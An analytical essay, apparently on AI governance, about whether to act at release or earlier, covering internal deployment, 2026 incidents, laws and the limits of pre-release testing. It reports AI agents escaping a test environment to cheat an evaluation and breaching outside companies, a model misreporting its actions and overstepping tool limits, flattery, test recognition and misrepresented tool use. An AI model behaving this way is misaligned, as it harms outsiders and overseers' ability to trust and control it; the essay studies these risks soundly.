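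Link and Phelan's theory also concerns the gap in health between rich and poor, which is different from the total amount of disease. Clean water saved many lives without ending that gap. Similarly, blocking one route to AI misuse can reduce total harm even if some people find another route. If a company stops its model from writing phishing emails, some criminals will move to another model, some will write worse emails themselves, and some may give up. The intervention's value depends on how many fall into each group.

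### The case for the last step

Reason's model became very popular, and some safety specialists think its users went too far. *Who moved my (Swiss) cheese?* criticises a "tenacious and dogmatic" search for latent conditions and argues that it has created the illusion that management is responsible for every error. The paper accepts that management often is responsible in major accidents, but it finds the explanation contrived in other cases and wants some of the effort to return to the person at the controls. According to a reference article from the database company EBSCO, Reason himself later questioned the focus on latent conditions far removed from an accident. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee, 2020) also reports wide criticism of the Swiss cheese model.

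In hindsight, an investigator can usually find an earlier decision about staffing, design or budgets that made an accident more likely, but before the accident that decision was one of thousands, and most of the others did no harm. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* warns that the assumptions built into an accident model directly shape the analysis and influence its results. An investigator who starts with Reason's model will probably look for latent conditions and find some. Reason's claim that these conditions exist is therefore easier to justify than his confidence that organisations can find them before an accident.

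The last step is usually more specific. A company knows what to do when told "Do not release this model until it has stopped giving instructions for making a nerve agent", but not when told to "reduce the pressure to release models quickly". The last step is also easier to observe, because an inspector can see whether a company ran a test and what the result was, but would struggle to measure how much fear of a competitor influenced the staff. And a known person is often responsible for it, such as the operator in the car or the executive who signs off a release, so it is clear whom to ask if the check fails.

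A late barrier can also stop harms with many different origins. Emergency braking helps whether a driver is tired, bored or watching television, so its designers don't need to know why the driver isn't paying attention. Removing each cause of inattention would take much longer, and new ones would keep appearing. Volvo's simulation of the Tempe crash suggests how much a late barrier might achieve.

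### Stability and specificity

The philosopher James Woodward's *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation* (2006) offers a way to compare near and distant causes without assuming that either is better. Woodward calls a causal relationship sensitive if it holds in the actual circumstances but would fail in somewhat different ones, and stable if it would still hold. For example, when Suzy throws a large rock squarely at a fragile bottle and the bottle breaks, the relationship between the throw and the breakage is stable because the bottle would also have broken if she had thrown a little later or in slightly warmer air.

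Suppose Billy has promised to throw a rock at a bottle if and only if Suzy scratches her nose. She scratches it, he throws the rock, and the bottle breaks. The breakage depends on the scratch, but it would not if Billy had stayed at home or made no promise. Woodward notes that each link in such a chain is less sensitive to changes in circumstances than the whole chain is. If four links each hold in 80 per cent of circumstances, independently of one another, the whole chain holds in only about 41 per cent. The connection between a cause and its effect therefore tends to be less stable when the cause is more distant, which is a good reason to prefer the nearer of two causes that are otherwise equal.

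People who want to prevent harm, however, need a particular kind of stability. Woodward mainly asks whether the effect would still follow if the cause occurred, because he thinks this has more influence on how people judge causal claims. For prevention, it matters more whether the harm would be absent if the cause were absent. In his example, he assumes that nobody else is waiting to throw a rock. If ten other children were waiting, stopping Suzy would do little to protect the bottle, even though her throw was a near and stable cause of breakage. It would be better to find out why the children were throwing rocks, or to put the bottle in a cupboard. Using the cupboard is also a late intervention, but it protects the bottle from every child.

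Woodward also describes two senses in which a cause can be specific. In the first, changing the cause gives fine control over the effect. A radio's tuning dial, for instance, lets a listener choose among many stations, while the on-off switch only turns the sound on or off. In the second, the cause has few other effects. Near causes are often specific in both senses. A filter that blocks requests about one poison can be made strict or lenient, and it doesn't affect most users. A rule that slowed every company's releases would reduce the pressure on safety staff, but it would also delay useful products.

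A cause's lack of specificity can be an advantage when most of its effects are bad. Smoking damages health in many ways, so reducing it does good in many ways. This is why Dafoe's comparison of smoking with chemotherapy works as well as it does. Smoking is a distant cause of a cancer death compared with the tumour, but its link to cancer is stable enough to act on, and governments lose little of value when people smoke less. Commercial pressure on AI companies is a more awkward target because it encourages both rushed tests and better or cheaper products.

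It is better to act on a near cause when every route to the harm passes through it and it has few substitutes, or when the distant cause also does a lot of good. It is better to act on a distant cause when the near causes easily replace one another, as long as the distant cause has a stable link to the harm and changing it would do little damage elsewhere. Whether the decision to release an AI model is the better place to act depends partly on what other companies offer. If no one else offers a model with some dangerous capability, a company that holds its model back prevents every misuse that would have needed that capability. If criminals can get the same capability from a competitor a week later, the company's decision is just as close to the harm but prevents much less of it.

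## When deployment begins

Premise 2 places the chance to act just before deployment or use, which assumes that a system has one such moment. Many products do, such as toys, which a toymaker can test for choking hazards before they reach the shops and which can hardly hurt a child until then. An AI company, by contrast, may have its own staff use a new model months before the public sees it, then offer it to a few partners, and keep changing it after release. The company can check the model before each of these steps, so the premise covers several moments. In 2026, models that companies were still testing broke into other organisations' systems, and a check just before release would have come too late to prevent that.

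### Who can still stop a model

Most companies keep the weights of their strongest models on their own computers after release, and users send requests over the internet. The companies can therefore refuse a customer, add a filter or withdraw a model, and a government can sometimes force them to. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* reported in June 2026 that US officials had made Anthropic take its model Fable offline after release. The officials had reportedly raised no objection when Anthropic announced its plans.

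When a developer releases open weights, anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines. The developer can take down the download page, but existing copies keep working, and their owners can retrain them to remove safeguards. Premise 2 fits this kind of release best, because the developer has a last chance to act just before releasing the weights.

When a company releases a model in stages, each widening of access is a separate decision, and problems that the first users find can inform the next one. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, at the US government's request. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would approve access customer by customer during this preview, and that he hoped for a broader release a couple of weeks later.

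Models also change after release. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reported in April 2025 that developers increasingly updated models without fully retraining them. OpenAI planned to keep up with automated tests, supplemented by in-depth reviews. A review of the original model doesn't cover later versions, so the company needs a rule for deciding which changes are large enough to require a new review.

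| Form of deployment | Who can stop it | What stopping leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Release through an interface | The company, or a government that can compel it | Harm that users have already done |
| Release of open weights | Nobody, once copies have spread | Every copy |
| Staged access | The company or government, before each new group | Harm by the groups already admitted |
| Continual updates | The company, by restoring an earlier version | Harm done by the faulty version |
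| Internal deployment | The company, or an outsider with the knowledge and legal power to act | The weights, which someone could still steal |

Internal deployment is the hardest of these for outsiders to stop, because they may not know it has begun. It also makes it harder to separate harm before deployment from harm after it, a distinction the MIT repository's timing data depend on.

### Harm before release

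METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, set out the case against relying on a check before release in January 2025. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* observes that such checks suit products whose main danger is to the customer, such as cars, toys and medical devices. A powerful AI model can endanger people who never use it, and it can do so while it is still inside the company. The essay describes three ways in which this could happen:

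- Somebody steals the weights, or the technical secrets needed to build a similar model, and uses them to do harm.
- Employees misuse the model for ideological or practical reasons, perhaps in secret.
- The model pursues goals that nobody intended. It might sabotage research, copy its weights to computers outside the company's control, or win people over to help it, and some of this could happen during training.

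A company can end internal misuse by ending internal use. But once it has trained a model, the weights could be stolen even if it never runs the model again. METR therefore regards training as much less reversible than internal use or release through an interface. The last good time to prevent theft is before training, when the company can still delay building a model it can't yet protect.

METR therefore recommends that companies forecast what a model will be able to do before they train it and, at the very least, test it for dangerous capabilities before many of their own staff use it. It also recommends that they secure the weights, monitor internal use, protect whistleblowers and publish their rules for deciding when to go ahead.

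METR also accepted much of premise 2. It acknowledged in its notes that testing before release can prevent many harms, including cybercrime by outside users and the mass spread of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction. It thought such testing was probably necessary and did not want companies to stop it, but it objected that the other measures were far more neglected.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) requires safeguards at different moments depending on how capable a model is. A model with a "High" level of some dangerous capability needs sufficient safeguards before deployment. A model that reaches the "Critical" level needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to deploy it. One difficulty is that a company may have to train and test a model to learn that it has reached the Critical level.

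### The incidents of 2026

METR's argument was mostly a warning when it was published, but a clear case followed eighteen months later. According to OpenAI's technical report, a group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, between 11 and 13 July 2026. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the agents had got out of a test environment to cheat on an internal evaluation, and that they were later found to have breached a second company. OpenAI said it had intentionally left its safeguards off for the test. Its monitoring also failed to flag the agents' activity.

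On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations during its own security evaluations, the earliest in April. Anadolu Agency reported that harmful software produced by one model ran on 15 systems. Gioino notes that the models were running without the monitoring and filters that Anthropic uses on its public versions. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

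OpenAI had another failure on 20 September, this time during training. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on OpenAI's later account, says that a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

In the causal chain set out at the start, the July attacks belong to testing and the September failure to training. The first harm therefore came before release and use, although harm comes after both in the table. Uber's self-driving car was also still being tested when it killed Elaine Herzberg, so the pattern is older than these models. But Uber had chosen to test on a public road, while OpenAI and Anthropic had not meant their models to reach outside organisations.

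These incidents support one part of METR's argument much more than the others. They show that a model can do unintended harm to outsiders before release. They don't show that anyone stole a model or that employees misused one. They also don't show that total harm is now greater before release than after it, since the victims were a handful of organisations and a popular model may have many millions of users.

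Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, the centre that Dafoe founded, said the incidents suggest that the tests companies publish may not represent the conditions in which they run their models, Gioino reports. Testing the public version of a model, with its filters on, reveals little about what the same model will do inside the company with them off. Chan said that missing safeguards were "potentially a factor" in some of the incidents, but did not point to a specific one.

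In another case, internal use revealed a problem before the public encountered it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on hard problems for long periods, whose persistence also gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. OpenAI's existing tests missed some of these failures, but staff saw them during limited internal use. OpenAI paused access and built new tests based on these failures. It then restored limited access, according to Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*. Internal deployment created risk, but it was also a more realistic test than the earlier ones.

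### Whether release is still the important barrier

The attack on Hugging Face led some evaluators to ask for outside testing during training. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, wrote that external deployment "is just no longer the important barrier for harm". He argued that a smart model with the wrong goals will already do damage during training or internal tests. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* quotes him alongside testers who say they get less and less time with models before release.

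Hobbhahn's claim is convincing for models that act against their developers' wishes. Such a model needs only the means to act, which a company may provide by connecting it to tools and networks for a test. The claim is much weaker for misuse, because a criminal can't use a model to write phishing emails until the company releases it, unless he steals it.

Testing earlier does not remove all the risk, because an evaluator usually has to run a model to find out what it can do. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during such a run. A company that tests earlier therefore still needs some protection during the tests. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that earlier testing, tighter containment and monitoring would all help, but that it is hard to build a secure box for something much smarter than its builders.

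Dafoe's wording can cover these cases, since he wrote of a chance to act before a system is "deployed or used", and an evaluation is arguably a use. Someone at OpenAI could have inspected the test environment just before the agents started work in July. On this reading premise 2 still holds, but it no longer identifies a single date that a regulator could insist on. A chance to act comes whenever a company gives a model access to new tools, networks or people, and a large developer may do that many times a week.

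OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) has since divided a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. During research, when OpenAI is least sure how a model will behave, it trains and tests the model in closed environments and relies mainly on containment and monitoring. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access. As access to a model widens, OpenAI depends more on the model's good behaviour and on controls built into the surrounding system.

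Internal deployment matters because employees can then connect a model to the wider internet and to the company's messages, code and internal infrastructure, as ITHome explains. OpenAI says it can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of the order. An emergency stop gives people a chance to act after a check has failed, but only if somebody notices in time.

OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. It also paused part of its training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the new security standards caused significant costs and delays to research, and that monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing needed for the work it covers. So a company can stop at the training stage, but OpenAI still judges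 whether its own models should advance. Its internal Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and a committee of its foundation's board oversees them.

### A fixed wait before internal use

Some researchers want a rule that leaves less to a company's judgement. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes that a company should have to test a new model for a fixed minimum period before its staff can use it for anything else. The rule would work as follows:

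1. During training, the company regularly saves copies of the model, called checkpoints.
2. It sends an outside auditor a hash of a checkpoint, which is a short fingerprint of the exact weights. The company can't then quietly substitute a different version.
3. For a set number of days, it may use that checkpoint only for safety testing. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems take longer to appear in more capable models.
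4. In an emergency, the auditor can release one named checkpoint early, for instance to counter another model that is already doing damage.

The rule would apply only to models that are above a minimum level of capability and substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait. Training could continue during the wait. annawang argues that blocking training too would give companies a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing, and that their research ideas would pile up during the delay and might produce a sudden jump in capability afterwards. But a rule that lets training continue can't prevent harm during training, such as the failure of 20 September.

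Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a narrower proposal on 30 November. His main worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors without human involvement. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes "speed limits" on this process among five principles for legislation. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, during which staff may still use the model for security and safety research if they have confirmed it is safe to use internally. Annawang's rule would also stop staff from using the model for ordinary office work or product development.

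The gap between 14 days and 60 gives some idea of the cost. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* attributes it to pressure from investors, who want the models that keep a company competitive. Anthropic had floated its shares only that month. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company had also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, and that Amodei wrote of "costly delays" from holding back models inside and outside the company. But Amodei said the training delay had helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

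In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate how much the proposed wait would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI). They find that a 60-day wait delays it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The effect is small because researchers carry on with the best AI model they already have, which is only slightly worse. In his September essay, Amodei had hoped that pacing might provide an extra year or two, and 126 days is about a third of one year. The estimates depend on the forecasting model's assumptions about how AI speeds up research, which nobody has been able to check against a real case of superintelligence.

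A wait could still be worthwhile because it guarantees time for testing. But if the aim is to slow development, other tools may be at least as good. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) compare waits with a cap on the share of its computing power that a company may spend on making models more capable. They slightly favour the cap, which would slow research immediately, but they see longer-term benefits in a wait and would ideally combine the two.

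People also disagree about when the waiting period should start. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel supports a 60-day wait but would begin it only when the company releases the model to the public. AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, summarises the argument that releasing a model is risky but letting it build its successor is riskier, so a company should take the smaller risk first. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, would likewise let companies use only publicly released models for internal research. He calculates that from late February to late September 2026, Anthropic's internal models averaged about 5 points ahead of its public ones on a capability index. He thinks such a gap leaves the public uninformed and intensifies the race between companies.

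This reverses the usual order, in which internal use comes first and release needs the stricter check. The argument works well for a model that might pursue its own goals, since it could do lasting damage by shaping its successors. It works less well for a model whose main danger is that it could help someone make a pathogen. A few vetted scientists can probably use that model more safely than the public can, and releasing it early would create the risk that a check before release is meant to prevent.

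But a check on release alone also has a drawback. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against holding models back from the public unless companies also delay development and internal deployment. If companies delay only the public release, the strongest models keep improving where few outsiders can see them.

### The moments that the law picks

Legislators have had to choose a moment too, and three laws have made different choices.

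| Law | Moment | What the law requires | Does it reach a model used only inside the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | First supply on the EU market | Documentation, and risk assessment for the most powerful general-purpose models | Mostly not |
| California's SB 53 | Release to others, and internal use | Published safety information, and assessment of catastrophic risk | Yes |
| EU Product Liability Directive | For as long as the manufacturer keeps control | Compensation for people harmed by a defective product | Only if the company puts it into service in the EU |

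Under the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, most duties for general-purpose models begin with "placing on the market", which means first supplying a model in the EU in the course of business, whether or not anyone pays. The Act generally leaves out research, testing and development before that point, so it comes fairly close to premise 2. But some of its rules, which have applied to these models since August 2025, take effect earlier or later. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the computing threshold for the strictest rules, so notice can be due before training ends. The Commission can also order a company to withdraw or recall a model already on the market. Such an order would work much better on a model offered through an interface than on one whose weights thousands of people have downloaded.

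California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, and requires developers to publish a transparency report by the time they deploy. It also requires the largest developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades their oversight. They must send summaries of their assessments of these risks to the state's emergency services office, normally every three months. The threshold for a catastrophe is high, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars of damage from one incident. SB 53 therefore recognises that internal use can be dangerous, but it relies on disclosure and does not require developers to get the state's permission before they proceed.

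Amodei wants the law to go further. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese summary of his November essay, says he would require a risk assessment at three points: when training of a new frontier model starts, when internal use starts, and at general release. Authorities could block any of the three under clear procedures. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports these assessments but doubts that they will bind a company that wants to evade them. He complains that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53 while keeping a separate policy that it treats as the real one.

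The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Under the older rules, a manufacturer could usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. The new directive removes that defence if the manufacturer controls the product's software updates and the defect comes from an update or from the lack of one needed for safety. A developer that hosts its own model and keeps updating it could therefore stay liable for years after release. But the directive provides compensation only to individuals, so a company in Hugging Face's position would have to seek damages under other law.

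## What checks before release can prevent

Premise 3, that acting just before deployment prevents the harm, is true of dangers that testers know to look for and that appear often enough in tests, provided somebody is willing to stop the release. It is much less true of rare failures and of harms that depend on what people do with a model once they have it. In September 2026, OpenAI withheld a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of test results. But in April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o that had done well in its tests, then withdrew it within days because it flattered users.

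### The comparison with drug approval

In 1937 the chemist Harold Watkins developed a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a common treatment for strep throat. His employer checked its flavour, appearance and smell, then shipped 633 crates around the United States. A month later, after doctors had reported deaths, an outside laboratory ran the first toxicity test and found a poison used as antifreeze. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to recover the drug, but more than 100 people died.

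In 1938, Congress required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before they could sell it. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing the most capable AI models, uses this history to argue for approval regulation, under which a company can't sell a product until a regulator has approved it based on experiments. Such checks have prevented harm. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, later rejected an application to sell thalidomide, which turned out to cause birth defects. The drug affected 17 births in the US, and most of the harm occurred abroad.

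Several features of AI make the comparison with drug approval attractive. In 2024 the most capable models cost around $100 million to train, so few companies could build them, and a regulator could ignore any model trained with less than a set amount of computing. Somebody at the company has to decide to release a model, so it is clear whom to stop. The company also wants to sell the model, which gives a regulator leverage to demand safety information it would otherwise keep private. A check before release matters most when nobody can undo the release, as with open weights, because no agency could collect every copy the way the FDA could collect bottles of a drug.

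The proposal is modeled mainly on aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves each new type of aircraft. It cites US commercial aviation's record of only two deaths since 2010, with over ten million flights a year. But approval is only part of the reason for this record, since pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers also keep planes safe. The figure also leaves out the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which happened abroad in a type of plane the FAA had approved.

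For each AI model above the computing threshold, the scheme would have four steps:

1. Before training, the company applies for permission. It estimates what the model will be able to do and explains how it will keep the model secure.
2. During training, the regulator sets safety requirements and the company plans an experiment to test each one.
3. After training, the company runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
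4. If the model meets every requirement, the regulator sets conditions for its release and can later order a recall.

Only the third step is the check that premise 3 describes. *Certified Safe* recommends regulating from early development onwards, to guard against theft and unauthorised internal use. Two of the challenges it lists bear directly on premise 3: writing a complete list of requirements for a safe release, and finding a reliable experiment for each. The laboratory that tested Watkins's drug had an easier job, because chemists already knew how to look for poison. The FDA also approves a drug for particular conditions, whereas a general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) accordingly draws lessons from the agency rather than treating it as a road map.

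The US government has moved towards a check of this kind but has not published what a model must do to pass. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that asks companies to give the government access to models with advanced cyber capabilities up to 30 days before other partners. Gold reported in *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models* (2026) that an earlier draft allowed 90 days, but many AI companies preferred a shorter review. Sharing is voluntary, and the order states that the arrangement does not authorise mandatory licensing. A classified benchmark will determine which models are covered, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

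Secrecy makes it harder for a company to train a model just to pass the tests. But the government can evidently hold up a release, and secrecy also keeps developers from working out in advance what would satisfy it. In July the libertarian Cato Institute (2026) complained that models had been evaluated, withdrawn and re-released while nobody knew what had made them too dangerous or what would make them safe enough. The framework was still unpublished in October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called it a "de facto" licensing system.

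### An update that did well in its tests

The GPT-4o update shows that a company can test a model in several ways and still miss what is wrong with it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was so sycophantic that it validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. It believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

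OpenAI had checked the update in four ways before the full launch.

| Check | What it measured | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Results generally looked good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, as well as answers to high-stakes questions such as those about suicide | They did not stop the launch |
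| Hands-on testing by staff | Whether the model seemed helpful and respectful in use | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |
| A trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

None of these checks specifically measured flattery. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The user trial was highly realistic because it used people's real conversations, but it measured whether they liked the answers, and people often like flattery. User ratings had also helped cause the problem during training, so the trial was poorly suited to catching it.

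The testers' unease was the one useful warning, and OpenAI decided to launch anyway because the other results were good. It later called this the wrong decision. The update reached all users on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours. OpenAI could make these changes because it ran the model on its own computers, so monitoring after release limited the harm that the check had failed to prevent.

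OpenAI promised that problems such as deception and unreliability could block future launches, even if it could not measure them perfectly. Before this promise, it had used its tests for deception more to track progress than to stop releases.

### A model that OpenAI withheld

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in October 2026, but shelved the release in late September after internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the model's predecessor. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in some tests the model gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. The model also went beyond the tasks it was permitted to do without checking with the user.

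The model was better than its predecessor at completing complex tasks, which made the decision harder. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that it was less prone to "model laziness", stopping before a task was finished. But it sometimes used outside tools or services when this could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to keep an agent within its permitted limits while letting it push through obstacles.

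This case supports Premise 3. OpenAI knew which behaviours to test for, found them, and stopped the release before the public could use the model. But nobody can say how much harm the model would have done. OpenAI was also under heavy scrutiny at the time because its agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Another company, or OpenAI under less scrutiny, might have seen the same results and released the model.

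The underlying model remains in use for development. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI will look for the cause of the problems and use training that rewards the correct behaviour. A later version may be more honest, or it may only have learned to do better on these tests. To tell the difference, OpenAI will need tests that it has not used in training.

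### What a clean result proves

Suppose that a company runs 10,000 trials of a model and sees no failures. If the model fails with probability *p* in each trial, independently of the others, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)^10,000. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)^10,000 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.0003, or 3 in 10,000.

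If the true failure rate were higher than 3 in 10,000, a run of 10,000 trials would produce at least one failure more than 95 per cent of the time. A lower rate could easily escape notice, so a run without failures can't show that the rate is zero. At 3 in 10,000, a billion uses would produce 300,000 failures. The upper bound on the failure rate is about three divided by the number of trials, so a company that wanted to lower it to one in a million would need about three million trials without a failure.

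How much this matters depends on the kind of failure. A company may be able to tolerate 300,000 clumsy answers in a billion, but a single answer that helps someone make a nerve agent could be a disaster.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and represent how people will use the model. Testing ten thousand versions of the same question reveals little more than testing one. Malicious users choose their requests deliberately. Once one finds wording that gets round a safeguard, he can repeat it and pass it on, so the failure rate among them may be far above the bound.

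### Models that recognise tests

Tests often look different from ordinary use, and models can detect the difference. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked the OpenAI model GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own behaviour came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9 to 100 per cent of the records from several sets of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of those from real conversations. It seems to have identified the tests by their exam-style questions and requests for a file with an obvious name.

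A model that can recognise a test when asked may still behave the same way in one, so the researchers also looked at the reasoning that GPT-5.2 wrote out before acting. In tests of its alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend, 62 to 76 per cent of records included reasoning about how someone might be monitoring or grading it, compared with 0.12 per cent for real conversations. This makes good results in those tests harder to trust, though it doesn't prove that they were false.

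Business Standard reports that Anthropic, in a paper of 13 November 2026, criticised tests that judge a model by its answer to a single question. Someone planning a romance scam might claim to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question could seem harmless, even though the whole conversation shows an intention to target vulnerable people. Anthropic recommends having another AI model play the user and respond to the tested model's answers, then failing the tested model if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point. It also warns against rewarding refusals alone, because a model that refuses every question about suicide would score well but could leave a person in distress without help.

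Better tests take time and money, and outside testers are often short of both. Some told Axios that they now get days with a new model instead of weeks. Several testers may have to share one connection with a usage cap, which rules out large tests. EquiStamp, a testing company, was asked to build a harder cybersecurity test based on unpublished software flaws. Chris Canal, who runs it, said that his team would have to buy information about such flaws to do this responsibly. A single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he would have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments. Access is also voluntary, so testers have to stay on good terms with the companies they examine. Lawrence Chan thought this was why deadlines were short and access was limited. A legal right of access would mean testers no longer depended on the companies' goodwill, but models could still recognise the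 tests.

### Whether a model can be safe by itself

A test can also leave out the situation in which people will use the model. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that most questions about safety make sense only in a specified context.

Narayanan and Kapoor use phishing as an example. A phishing email may mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to click a link. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which is never shown to the model that writes the email. The only sure way to stop the model from writing such emails is to stop it from writing emails at all. They conclude that the main defences against misuse have to be outside the model, where the attack arrives. For phishing, these are email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses.

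They apply the argument mainly to misuse and think it holds less strongly for accidents and bias. They also allow exceptions such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. They still want experts to test what attackers could do with a model, because the results can warn defenders early. They would rather have outsiders lead this work, because a developer might prefer not to find out that its model is good at hacking, since it would then have to admit that it was knowingly releasing such a model.

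*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts several of Narayanan and Kapoor's points but rejects their blanket claim, arguing that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or setting around it. The disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor accept, for instance, that a developer may reasonably stop a model from making any nude images, even though the model can't determine whether the person shown has consented. Users lose fairly little from that rule, whereas a ban on writing emails would make the model useless for much ordinary work.

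Restricting a model works best when harmful requests fall into a narrow area that most people can do without. Detailed instructions for making a nerve agent are probably in such an area. General questions about growing cells in a laboratory are not, although a bioterrorist might ask them too. A check before release can confirm that a model refuses to give nerve agent instructions, but it can't establish who will ask about growing cells or why.

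The phishing argument also assumes that the attacker gives the model only a small part of the job. A model that carries out a whole attack, from choosing the victims to stealing their files, has much more evidence of what is going on, and testers can run it through the same steps. But an attacker can still split the work among several accounts or models. The company may have a better chance of catching the attacker after release, when it can review hundreds of requests from one account together.

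### Simulating deployment

One reply to these objections is that companies can make tests much more like real use. In June 2026 OpenAI published a method that tries out a new model on conversations people have already had with an older one. Williams and colleagues describe the steps:

1. They take a random sample of recent conversations, after removing details that identify the users.
2. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply.
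3. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehaviour, and AI graders count the known kinds.
4. The share of bad replies serves as a forecast of the rate after release.
5. If OpenAI releases the model, they repeat the count on real conversations to see how good the forecast was.

The method largely prevents models from recognising tests. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1 per cent of simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real conversations.

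Simulating deployment before release gives useful but uneven forecasts. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or lying about using tools. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15 in 100,000.

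The researchers compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. When the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. This is encouraging, but nobody knows before release which rates will change that much. For GPT-5.4, where the researchers fixed their forecasts before seeing the outcomes, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same.

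The simulation's worst error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real environments, which engineers may be able to reduce. The method did better on GPT-5.1, where this behaviour first appeared. When the researchers later simulated that release, the audit found calculator hacking, so OpenAI could have known about it before release.

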